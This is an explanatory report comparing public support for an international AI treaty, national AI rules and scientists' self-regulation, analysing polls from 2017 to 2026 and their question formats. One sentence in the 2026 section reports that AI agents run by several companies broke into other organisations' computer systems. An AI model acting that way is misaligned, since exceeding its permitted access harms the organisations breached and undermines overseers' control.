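# Public support for an international AI treaty compared with national policy and scientific self-regulation

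## What are the three forms of AI rule, and how do surveys ask about them?

Rules for artificial intelligence (AI) can come from a national government, from an agreement between states, or from the scientists who work on the technology. Survey researchers have asked the public about all three, but seldom together. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies that ran between 2014 and 2023. A single figure for public support for an AI treaty means little unless the reader knows what kind of treaty the pollster described and what alternatives respondents could choose.

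### National policy

National AI policy means the laws, agencies and official guidance that one country's government creates. Laws bind the people and firms they cover, while guidance is only advisory. For example, a health ministry might publish principles for hospitals that buy diagnostic software, but a hospital could ignore them without breaking the law.

The European Union's (EU) 2024 AI Act is binding. Its rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Although the EU is not a country, the Act is closer to a national law than to a treaty, because it applies directly to companies that sell or use AI within a territory, and public authorities enforce it there. In a poll, someone in France who is asked about national rules may think of French or EU law.

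### A binding international agreement

A treaty is a binding international agreement, which means states have a legal duty to keep it, whether or not an agency enforces it. The main example for AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind (Council of Europe, 2026).

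The Council of Europe (2024) convention requires each party to adopt or maintain measures that keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The main duties cover public authorities and anyone acting for them. For private companies, a government may either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Each party sets up its own oversight body and reports to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining. The convention provides for no international inspectors, and a state can leave with a little over three months' notice.

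The convention was also not in force by late October 2026. It needs five ratifications, including three from member states of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories at that point, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state, so all three member-state ratifications were still missing. When it ratified, the EU declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through its own AI Act. Treaties often oblige governments to make domestic rules in this way, so a survey respondent can consistently approve of both a treaty and a national law.

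The convention does not limit how powerful AI may become. It excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It does not ban any use of AI, but requires each government to assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

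Some researchers have proposed treaties to restrict advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as a threat to human survival. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the training of AI models. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), training runs above 10²² floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, would need monitoring, and no run could exceed 10²⁴. MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 about 30 models, the first being GPT-4, had passed 10²⁵, ten times that limit. States would also have to move large clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities, restrict some kinds of research and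 accept inspections at short notice. As a last resort, the draft would allow military strikes on a facility building superintelligence.

A respondent who approves of "an international treaty on AI" could be thinking of a human-rights convention that mostly leaves AI laboratories alone, or of one that limits what they may build.

### Rules set by scientists

Scientific self-regulation means rules that researchers set for themselves through scientific societies, conferences, journals or shared pledges. The usual model is a 1975 meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, where biologists discussed recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining DNA from different sources. Nobody knew how the resulting molecules would behave inside living organisms. According to *Trust in Science*, researchers worried most about experiments with antibiotic-resistance genes, bacterial toxins and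 sequences from viruses that could cause cancer.

Scientists had raised the alarm themselves. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a summer school in Sicily in the summer of 1971, where the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg lectured on his work and, by his recollection, about eighty people stayed up until midnight discussing the hazards. In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter in *Science* that called for a voluntary halt to two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already carry, and linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the letter also called for the meeting at Asilomar, and three working groups made a preliminary assessment of the hazards for it. Guidelines for the United States and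 Western Europe followed over the next five years.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a later conference for AI researchers, also at Asilomar, that produced 23 principles. The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) call for teams to cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety, and for strict controls on AI systems that can improve or copy themselves. Most of the principles use the word "should" and a few use "must", but none provides a penalty or a body to check that signers comply. The list has 5,720 signatures. An earlier count listed 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other endorsers, so most of the signers at that point were from outside those fields, even though the principles are a standard example of rules made by scientists.

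Scientific self-regulation and company self-regulation, the rules that AI firms set for themselves, reflect different interests, although the distinction is less clear in AI because many leading researchers work for companies. A respondent may oppose letting firms police their own products but welcome rules from a scientific society, so a poll about "industry" or "tech companies" does not measure support for scientific self-regulation.

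### Who makes a rule, and how strongly it binds

A national policy can be stricter than a treaty, so the three forms can't be ranked by strictness with treaties at the top and scientists' pledges at the bottom. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, outline a bill for the United States alone that would prohibit superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place, and send violators to prison for up to 20 years. The bill is far stricter than the Council of Europe's treaty.

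International statements can have no legal force. One example is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which 22 presidents, prime ministers and other senior officials signed in September 2026. It asks companies for mandatory testing before release, and asks members of the United Nations to explore an international institution that could set standards and verify that states follow them.

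Sometimes it is hard to tell who is making the rules. In November 2026, six governments, ten companies and four civil-society groups signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). They promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and agreed to publish findings that are not sensitive. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it "lacks teeth". The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

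Survey questions often combine who makes the rules with whether the rules are binding. Suppose a pollster offers a choice between "a binding treaty" and "voluntary guidelines written by scientists", and most people choose the treaty. They may prefer rules made by states, or they may prefer binding rules and would have been just as happy with binding rules from scientists. To tell which, the survey would have to vary the rule-maker while keeping the rules equally binding.

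### Separate approval and single choice

A separate-approval question asks respondents to say yes or no to one proposal, so they can say yes to several in turn. In September 2023 the polling firm Ipsos asked people in the United Kingdom whether various bodies were doing too little to regulate AI. Dreksler and colleagues report that 60% thought so of the UK government, 64% of governments working together internationally, and 57% of technology and social media companies. Since 60% and 64% add up to 124%, at least 24% of the sample must have faulted both their own government and governments jointly. The question measured dissatisfaction with current efforts, which is close to approval of more rules but not the same. Respondents can also approve of a proposal without giving anything up, and Dreksler and colleagues caution that surveys seldom present the trade-offs between options or ask whether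 the options are feasible.

Single-choice questions ask respondents to pick one form of regulation over another. In July 2023 YouGov and the AI Policy Institute gave US voters arguments on the issue, then asked them to choose between international and national regulation of AI. 41% chose international regulation, 24% chose national regulation, 12% chose neither and 23% were unsure. In the same poll, 57% chose government regulation and 18% chose self-regulation. The self-regulation option was worded "industry has more expertise and should self-regulate", so the 18% chose self-regulation by companies. The question did not offer self-regulation by scientists.

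The two question formats can produce different rankings of the same proposals, even when the same people answer both. For example, a pollster might ask 100 people about each form separately and find that 75 approve of national rules, 73 of a treaty and 50 of rules set by scientists. When asked which one form they want most, the same people could still put the treaty first.

The approvals add up to 198, so many residents must have said yes more than once. At least 48 approve of both national rules and a treaty, because 75 and 73 together exceed 100 by 48. One division of the town that fits the totals is this:

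| Residents | Approve of | Pick when they can name only one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | National rules, a treaty and scientists' rules | 28 treaty, 14 national, 8 scientists |
| 10 | National rules and a treaty | 6 treaty, 4 national |
| 15 | National rules only | 15 national |
| 13 | A treaty only | 13 treaty |
| 12 | None of them | 12 none |

Adding up the middle column gives the approval results. 75 residents approve of national rules (50 + 10 + 15) and 73 approve of the treaty (50 + 10 + 13). Only the 50 residents in the top row approve of scientists' rules.

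In the single-choice question, residents who approve of only one form pick that form, which gives national rules 15 votes and the treaty 13. Of the 60 residents who approve of both national rules and a treaty, 34 pick the treaty, 18 pick national rules and 8 pick scientists. The totals are 47 for the treaty, 33 for national rules, 8 for scientists and 12 for none.

The residents held the same views for both questions, but the approval question counted everyone who found a form acceptable, while the single-choice question counted only favourites. Support for scientists' rules falls most, from 50 to 8, because every resident who accepts them also accepts two other forms. No one could have predicted the treaty's win from the approval figures. If the 60 residents had leaned the other way, with 34 choosing national rules and 18 the treaty, national rules would have won by 49 to 31 with the same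 approvals.

### Conjoint experiments

In a conjoint experiment, researchers show each respondent two invented proposals side by side and ask which is better. A computer randomly sets each proposal's features, including who makes the rules, whether they are binding, and what the penalty is. Treaties therefore do not, on average, come with harsher penalties or stronger legal force than other proposals. If respondents choose treaties more often, the difference is due to who makes the rules. This is the cleanest way to separate who makes a rule from how strongly it binds. One such experiment, run in seven countries, compared international with national AI rules.

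These surveys usually report a marginal mean, which is the share of proposals with a given feature that respondents choose. If treaties appear in 1,000 proposals and respondents choose 540 of them, the marginal mean is 0.54. A value of 0.5 means respondents have no preference for or against the feature.

A marginal mean of 0.54 means that respondents chose proposals with a treaty 54% of the time, not that 54% of people want a treaty. When both proposals in a pair include a treaty, respondents must still choose one, so exactly half of those proposals win regardless of what people think of treaties. If there are three possible rule-makers and each is equally likely to appear, a third of treaty proposals face another treaty. Treaties must then win 56% of their contests against the other two rule-makers for the overall figure to reach 0.54 (1/3 × 0.50 + 2/3 × 0.56 = 0.54). Small departures from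 0.5 therefore slightly understate the preference. They also don't show how many people hold it, since a slight leaning among most respondents and a firm conviction among a few can produce the same number.

### Trust in an institution

In the fourth format, respondents say how much confidence they have in a body such as the government, the United Nations or a university. Some versions name a task, such as managing AI in the public interest. The answers don't show who respondents think should be in charge.

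British polls from 2023 show the gap between wanting the government to regulate AI and trusting it to do so well. In May, YouGov found that 69% of UK adults had little or no confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI effectively. In the Ipsos poll four months later, 60% thought the same government was doing too little. If the same people had answered both questions, at least 29% would have had to hold both views, though this is only a rough guide because the samples were different. A person can expect the government to regulate badly and still want it to try, because it is the one body that can force a company to obey. In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) also find across many surveys that people broadly support regulation but trust neither companies nor governments to carry it out well on their own.

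Someone may also trust what university scientists report about a model's dangers without wanting them to write the law, since nobody elected them and they cannot fine anyone. The task named in the question matters too. In October 2023, 76% of UK adults and 73% of US adults agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI for safety. That shows strong support for having experts test AI, which is a different job from deciding what rules it must meet.

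### The missing comparison

Few surveys ask the same people about all three forms. In August 2023, a survey asked US adults how large a role various groups should have in setting ethical standards for AI. Majorities favoured at least a moderate role for companies, government agencies, universities and independent groups of ethicists and technologists. Because the question was about groups, it could not include a treaty. An international survey from October 2022 found majorities for regulation by government and existing regulators (67%), by an independent AI regulator (67%), by industry (64%) and by a mixture of these (70%), but the options included neither scientists nor an agreement between states. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's 2018 survey of Americans covered the federal government, the United Nations and scientific organisations, but it asked about confidence in each body, not whose rules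 people wanted. Most comparisons between a treaty and scientists' rules therefore rely on separate surveys with different samples, dates and wording, so a gap of a few percentage points is weak evidence of any real preference.

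## How much support does each form get when people are asked about it separately?

No known survey has asked the same people to approve or reject national AI policy, a binding international agreement and scientists' own rules separately. Two American surveys, a 2017 poll by the company Morning Consult and a 2024 survey by the University of Maryland, asked about both national and international rules. Large majorities approved of both forms in each survey. National rules had slightly more support in 2017. In 2024 a national AI agency had slightly less support than two treaties, but those proposals differed in much more than who would make the rules.

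### The nearest thing to a three-way survey

For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 US adults who should determine whether and how to develop two kinds of advanced AI. Respondents, surveyed between 29 September and 5 October 2025, first read a description of each kind. "Expert-level" systems would work independently and match skilled humans at a wide range of tasks, while "superhuman" systems would far exceed the best humans at almost all mental work. For both kinds, the three most popular answers were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations, followed by technology companies in fourth place.

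The list included scientists and national governments, but an international scientific organisation differs from a treaty because it could be a learned society with members in many countries, whose advice no government has to follow. Respondents were also choosing who should decide whether the technology gets built at all, which is a larger question than who should write the rules for building it.

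Bryson Gillette asked about several policies separately. Nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. Those proposals specify how strict the rules should be but not who would make them, so a respondent could support heavy regulation while thinking of Congress, a treaty or a scientific body.

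### Morning Consult's 2017 poll

The earliest useful comparison is a Morning Consult poll of 2,200 Americans from April 2017, more than five years before the release of ChatGPT. Scherer (2017), in *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation*, reported that 71% supported national regulation of AI and 67% supported international regulation. Strong support was 37% for national and 35% for international regulation, and strong opposition was 4% and 5%, respectively.

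Support for national regulation varied little between groups. It was 74% among Republicans, 73% among Democrats and 62% among independents. Women (75%) were somewhat more supportive than men (67%), and income and education made almost no difference. Support for international regulation also varied little between groups.

Of these respondents, 21% had heard nothing at all about AI and another 27% had heard "not much". While 41% considered AI safe and 38% unsafe, 71% supported national regulation, so at least 12% of the sample must have thought AI safe and still supported regulating it (71 + 41 = 112). Scherer concluded that support was broad but not especially deep, and could change quickly.

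In the 2025 survey, Bryson Gillette asked respondents which of a list of things AI could already do. Those who scored higher were more likely to support strong regulation. Scherer also guessed that people who knew more about AI would be less keen on regulating it, but this result suggests otherwise, at least for knowledge that a test can measure. People who described themselves as experts, or who used AI often, also supported regulation but were more open to a role for technology companies.

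"International regulation" is a broader term than "treaty". It could mean binding law, shared technical standards or a new United Nations body, and people who liked any of these could say yes. The 67% therefore measures approval of international rules in general.

### Is the four-point gap real?

Support was 4 points higher for national regulation than for international regulation (71% to 67%). This gap comes entirely from people who supported one but not the other, so whether it could be due to sampling error depends on how many of them there were.

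Suppose all 2,200 respondents answered both questions. Let *b* be the share who supported only national regulation and *c* the share who supported only international regulation. The gap is *b* − *c*, and its standard error, the typical amount by which it would vary from one random sample to another, is

√[(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n*]

where *n* is the number of respondents. Morning Consult did not publish how answers to the two questions overlapped, so *b* and *c* are unknown. The totals of 71% and 67% do limit them, however. At one extreme, everyone who supported international regulation also supported national regulation. At the other, everyone who did not support national regulation supported international regulation.

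| Disagreement between the two answers | Both | National only | International only | Neither or unsure | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least possible (4%) | 67% | 4% | 0% | 29% | 0.4 points |
| Moderate (12%) | 63% | 8% | 4% | 25% | 0.7 points |
| Greatest possible (62%) | 38% | 33% | 29% | 0% | 1.7 points |

In the middle row, *b* is 0.08 and *c* is 0.04, so the formula gives √[(0.12 − 0.0016) / 2,200], or about 0.007 (0.7 points). The 4-point gap is more than five times that, and the usual 95% range is about 2.6 to 5.4 points. With the greatest possible disagreement, the range is 0.7 to 7.3 points, which still excludes zero.

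The gap is real under any plausible overlap between supporters of national and international regulation, although the test is less exact than it looks. Morning Consult rounded its percentages, so the true gap in the sample could be as small as 3 points. A 3-point gap would narrowly fail the usual test if answers to the two questions differed as much as possible. That is hard to believe, because it would require every opponent of national regulation, and all of the 15% who were unsure about it, to support international regulation. Pollsters also weight their samples to match the population, which normally adds some error.

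The gap in overall support is also small. At least 38% of respondents supported both forms, and probably far more did. The gap in strong support, 37% to 35%, is less certain. Its standard error is again about 0.7 points if 12% of respondents strongly supported only one form, but 1.8 points if nobody strongly supported both.

### The University of Maryland's briefed survey

Respondents in the 2017 poll reacted to a phrase. In a briefed survey, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation instead described each proposal in detail and gave people arguments on both sides before asking for their view. It surveyed 3,610 registered voters online between 16 and 23 February 2024 (Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

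Respondents first read an explanation of AI, its benefits so far and people's concerns about it. For each main proposal, they then read a description, judged how convincing the arguments for and against it were, rated it from 0 to 10, and finally said whether they favoured or opposed it. Experts from both sides of the debate had reviewed the text to check that it was balanced and used the strongest arguments.

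One proposal was to create a federal agency for AI. It would monitor AI programs, try to anticipate problems, and define best practices, which would be advisory. It would also recommend regulations to Congress and the executive branch and enforce the ones they adopted.

Another proposal was for a treaty on large-scale AI programs. Member states would agree on rules to ensure that people could always shut the programs down, that the programs were secure against hacking and misuse, and that they did not cause major unintended harm. Members would have to disclose information about their large AI projects, which an international agency would inspect. A separate treaty would ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and fire on a target without a human decision. A United Nations agency would enforce the ban through inspections.

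The Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the full question wording and exact results. The figures in the table are rounded to the nearest percentage point.

| Proposal | All in favour | Republicans | Democrats | Independents | Rated it above 5 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency for AI | 74% | 68% | 81% | 68% | 67% |
| Treaty creating an agency to regulate large-scale AI | 77% | 71% | 84% | 71% | 67% |
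| Treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 81% | 77% | 85% | 78% | 68% |

Each of the three proposals had support from large majorities in every political group. Democrats were more favourable than Republicans, by about 13 points on both the federal agency and the AI treaty and by 8 points on the weapons treaty. Republicans also gave the agency, the national option, the lowest approval of the three. In the most Republican congressional districts, the agency and the AI treaty had about the same approval, at 71% and 70%.

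Before rounding, support for the AI treaty was 2.8 points higher than support for the federal agency. Everyone answered the question about the agency, but only a random two-thirds of the sample, about 2,400 people, answered the one about the treaty. If answers to the two questions were unrelated, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.1 points. People who favoured one probably tended to favour the other, which would reduce the standard error, while weighting would increase it. Sampling error alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. However, the respondents had all volunteered for online panels, so these calculations are only a rough guide.

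The treaties' lead over the agency nearly disappears on the 0-to-10 scale, where 5 meant "just tolerable". About 67% of respondents rated the agency above 5, and almost exactly the same share rated the AI treaty above 5. The weapons treaty was only slightly higher at 68%, even though its final approval was 7 points above the agency's. If everyone who rated a proposal above 5 went on to favour it, people who rated it 5 or lower added 7 points to the agency's final approval, 10 to the AI treaty's and 13 to the weapons treaty's, which accounts for most of the treaties' lead.

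Most respondents (58%) also found the main objection to the AI treaty convincing, which was that inspections of private businesses by a global body would violate national sovereignty. Since 77% favoured the treaty, at least a third of respondents must have favoured it despite finding the objection convincing. Among Republicans, 61.5% found the objection convincing and 71% favoured the treaty, so at least 32% must have done both.

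### Why the Maryland proposals are not a fair match

The proposals addressed different dangers, so the results don't necessarily show a preference for treaties over national rules. The main argument for the federal agency was that AI could cause lasting harm that nobody can yet predict, and that existing agencies would each see only part of it. Before judging the AI treaty, respondents read that some experts feared programs beyond human control. They also read that more than half of AI experts in one survey gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, possibly including human extinction, although other experts called such fears unrealistic. The argument for the weapons treaty included the example of a swarm of thousands of drones attacking a city. Voters who favoured a treaty more strongly than the agency may have been responding to the greater danger.

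The powers differed as well. The federal agency would enforce unspecified regulations that others had adopted. The weapons treaty would ban one thing outright. The AI treaty included a guarantee that humans could always switch large programs off, which would appeal to people whether a treaty or a national law provided it. A fair comparison would ask people about a federal inspector and an international inspector with the same powers over the same AI projects.

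The final questions also differed in the degree of commitment they involved. Respondents said whether they favoured creating the federal agency, but for the treaties they said whether they favoured the United States "actively working with other nations to create" one. A person can support negotiations and later reject the result, so approval of the treaties may partly have been approval of negotiating them.

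The survey also mixed arguments for national and international rules. One of the two arguments for the federal agency was that it would help the United States lead in setting global standards for AI, and 80% of voters found that argument convincing. Some of the support for the national proposal may have come from people who wanted international rules. The agency also came before both treaties in the questionnaire, so respondents had read more about AI's dangers by the time they reached the treaties.

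Support for national policy varies with the proposal, as other questions in the same survey show. Kull and colleagues found that 81% supported requiring AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, to pass a government test before use. Letting the government audit such programs had 77% support, and letting it demand information about how companies trained them had 72%. For deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI, 83% supported compulsory labels, 84% a ban in campaign advertisements, and 86% a ban on publicly sharing pornographic ones without the consent of the person shown.

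All of these would be binding national rules, and support for them ranged from 72% to 86%. Both treaties fell inside that range, at 77% and 81%. The AI treaty was 5 points more popular than the demand for training information and 9 points less popular than the ban on pornographic deepfakes. In this survey, the content of a rule made more difference to support than whether it was national or international.

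### The 2025 repeat

The Maryland researchers repeated part of the survey with 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), support for the weapons treaty fell from 81% to 74%. The results cover five of the earlier national proposals but not the two most relevant items, the federal agency and the treaty on large-scale AI, so they don't show whether support for these two items changed.

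| Proposal | All, 2024 | All, 2025 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2025 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before use | 81% | 79% | 76% | 84% | 88% | 81% |
| Government audits | 77% | 78% | 74% | 82% | 82% | 78% |
| Disclosure of training information | 72% | 74% | 67% | 77% | 81% | 76% |
| Labels on deepfakes | 83% | 80% | 83% | 83% | 85% | 81% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% | 80% | 83% | 83% | 86% | 78% |
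| Treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% | 77% | 75% | 85% | 77% |

The 7-point fall is too large to be due to chance, since the standard error of the change is about 1.5 points. But the first sample consisted of registered voters and the second of adults in general, and the researchers drew them from different online panels, so some of the fall could reflect who answered.

Support for the national proposals changed by between +2 and −4 points, with an average fall of about 1 point, so the weapons treaty lost roughly 6 points more than the typical national proposal. If the new sample were simply less willing to approve of any rule, support for both should have fallen by a similar amount. The change in sample could still matter, because unregistered adults might be less supportive of treaties in particular.

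Democratic support fell for every proposal, and the 8-point drop for the treaty matched the drop on campaign deepfakes. Republican support for tests, audits and disclosure rose by 8 to 10 points, offsetting the Democratic decline, but there was no comparable rise for the treaty. Support among independents must also have fallen from its 2024 level of 78%, because the overall figure of 74% is lower than the figure for either party.

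Arguments for the treaty also became somewhat less convincing to respondents. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 81% found the main argument for the weapons ban convincing, down from 89%. The main argument against it, which included a warning that countries outside the treaty would gain an advantage, convinced 60%, up from 54%. Respondents also became more receptive to objections to national rules. The share persuaded that the government should wait for clear evidence of a problem before acting rose from 51% to 60%, yet support for testing AI programs before use barely changed.

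Support for the weapons ban is a poor measure of support for a treaty on AI as a whole, because the ban concerns how armies fight. The Program for Public Consultation notes that the US government opposed such a ban and was developing its own autonomous weapons. Someone could oppose the ban for military reasons and still want an international agency to inspect large AI projects.

### National rules in the polls of 2026

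By autumn 2026, AI safety had become a prominent political issue in the United States. Over several months, AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Some industry leaders had called for slower development, which President Trump rejected. Several pollsters measured support for American AI rules during this period.

The highest figures come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. In it, 91% of adults thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems, including 74% who thought it very important. "Guardrails" could mean laws or voluntary guidelines, so this result does not show whether people wanted binding rules. When asked about a binding rule, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed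 development, and 9% opposed it.

The second result is striking because support stayed high even though the question mentioned a drawback. The question also combined two forms of regulation. The government would presumably impose the requirement, but the word "independent" suggests that someone else, possibly scientists, might write the standards. Some of the 86% may therefore have liked the idea of rules written outside government but enforced by it.

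Support for a dedicated regulator was lower. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The same percentage favoured a federal agency in the Maryland survey in February 2024. The match may be a coincidence, because the Maryland voters read detailed arguments before answering, and the proposal they judged did not promise a bipartisan agency.

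Support is lower still when people are asked whether there should be *more* regulation. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more, up 6 points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, from summer 2026, 65% said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. People who believe that AI needs rules can still answer no if they think the existing rules are adequate.

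Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. These answers show which goals people value, but not how they want the government to pursue them. A respondent who values human control could favour laws, research or a treaty with China.

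Polls asked about the speed of AI development more than any other subject, but the answers are the least useful for learning who people think should make the rules, since a slowdown could come from a national law, a treaty or an agreement among companies. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026 and found that between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

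Party differences have varied too much for a simple explanation. Republicans and Democrats supported national regulation equally in 2017. Democrats were 13 points more favourable to a federal agency in February 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and Republicans were slightly more favourable to government tests and audits in August 2025, under Donald Trump. People might trust regulators more when their own party is in power, but that would not explain why Navigator Research found Democrats ahead again in October 2026, by 74% to 61%, with Trump still in office. The wording of the question may explain that result, since opponents of the administration could ask for "more regulation" as a way of saying that it has done too little.

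Independents have usually been less favourable than Republicans or Democrats. They trailed both on national regulation in 2017, on the federal tests and audits in 2025, and in the Navigator poll, where 56% wanted more regulation. This may be partly because they are less familiar with AI. In the 2025 Maryland survey, 46% of independents had heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI, compared with 27% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats. A quarter of independents rated tests before use as "just tolerable", about twice the rate among Republicans.

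All of these 2026 results concern American rules, American companies or the US government's priorities, and none measures approval of an agreement with other states. If they are compared with an older treaty figure, the answer depends on which poll is used. In 2024, 77% favoured the treaty on large-scale AI. Quinnipiac's 91% for guardrails would put national rules 14 points ahead of that figure, while Navigator's 66% for more regulation would put them 11 points behind.

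## Whom do people pick when they can name only one overseer?

When Americans can name only one overseer for AI, their choice depends heavily on the options listed. International bodies did well in two surveys of the public, from 2023 and 2025. A federal agency led in a 2026 survey, and technology companies led in a poll that offered no international option. These questions produce a ranking, which the approval questions could not do because most people supported both national and international rules.

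### The RAND survey

The most detailed survey of this kind comes from RAND, an American research organisation, which questioned 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 and weighted their answers to match the population. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78% rated the importance of having a responsible body monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher out of 10, and 48% rated it 10.

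RAND then asked about increasingly capable AI systems: "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" Respondents could pick one of seven answers, shown in random order: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above".

"None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who named an overseer, more than half picked either the multinational or the public-private partnership, while the US government and private firms had moderate support. The two partnerships' combined share of the whole sample was smaller, and may have been less than half, because that majority leaves out everyone who answered "none of the above".

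People who distrusted everyone on the list, or wanted someone who was not on it, had to choose "none of the above", which Sargent and colleagues treat as giving no opinion. The list left out scientists, universities and non-profit organisations, even though a non-profit was an example of a responsible body in the earlier question about monitoring.

A survey by the AI company Anthropic (2026) suggests that RAND's list left out many people's favourite overseer, independent experts. Of nearly 52,000 Americans surveyed in late 2025, 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while only 20% trusted international bodies, 20% the federal government and 15% AI companies. Respondents could evidently name more than one institution, because the shares for all the institutions add up to 117%, so the figures are not comparable with RAND's.

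The words "manage and operate" also limit what RAND's results show about views on rules, because a respondent could want private firms to run AI systems under a strict treaty. Sargent and colleagues chose this wording because they thought the public would find an abstract question about governance harder to answer.

Their description of multinational oversight includes two very different bodies. One is an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that would check what others build. The other is a "CERN for AI", a jointly funded laboratory like Europe's particle physics centre, which could run advanced AI itself. The label "a multinational partnership" fits both, and some respondents may have pictured a joint venture between multinational companies.

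### What predicts a preference for multinational oversight?

Sargent and colleagues used a multinomial logit regression, a method for relating people's characteristics to a choice among several options. For each option, the model estimates the odds of choosing it instead of "none of the above":

log(*P*(option) / *P*(none of the above)) = *a* + *b*₁ × monitoring + *b*₂ × US leadership + *b*₃ × concern about China + other terms

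The three named terms are respondents' ratings of how important it is to monitor advanced AI, how important US leadership in AI is, and how concerned they would be if China led. The other terms cover age, income and sex. Each option has its own values of *a* and *b*.

The coefficient on monitoring is 0.208 for a multinational partnership. Each extra point of importance therefore multiplies the odds of choosing that option over "none of the above" by about 1.23 (the exponential of 0.208). Five extra points multiply the odds by about 2.8 (1.23⁵).

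The table shows all the coefficients on the three ratings converted in this way. A figure above 1 means a higher rating goes with higher odds of choosing that option over "none of the above". A figure of 1 would mean no relationship, and figures in brackets are not statistically distinguishable from 1.

| Option | Each extra point on monitoring | Each extra point on US leadership | Each extra point of concern about China |
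|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | 1.23 | 1.18 | (0.96) |
| Public-private partnership | (1.02) | 1.28 | (1.04) |
| US government | 1.12 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| Private firms | 0.91 | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| Foreign government | 0.69 | 1.27 | (1.12) |
| No oversight necessary | 0.73 | 1.31 | (1.00) |

When the odds of choosing an option are 2.8 times as high, the share of people choosing it can rise by a smaller factor. Suppose that among people who rate monitoring at 5, 40% choose "none of the above", 15% choose each of the two partnerships, 12% the US government, 12% private firms, 4% no oversight and 2% a foreign government. These shares are invented, but we can apply the coefficients to them to predict the choices of otherwise similar people who rate monitoring at 10. The multinational partnership's share would roughly double, from 15% to 33%, while the US government's would rise from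 12% to 16% and private firms' would fall from 12% to 6%.

People who care more about monitoring therefore lean towards both governmental and multinational oversight, but more towards multinational. Dividing one multiplier by the other shows that each extra point raises the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over the US government by about 10%, and five points raise them by about 60%. Sargent and colleagues compare each option only with "none of the above", so they do not test whether this difference could be due to chance.

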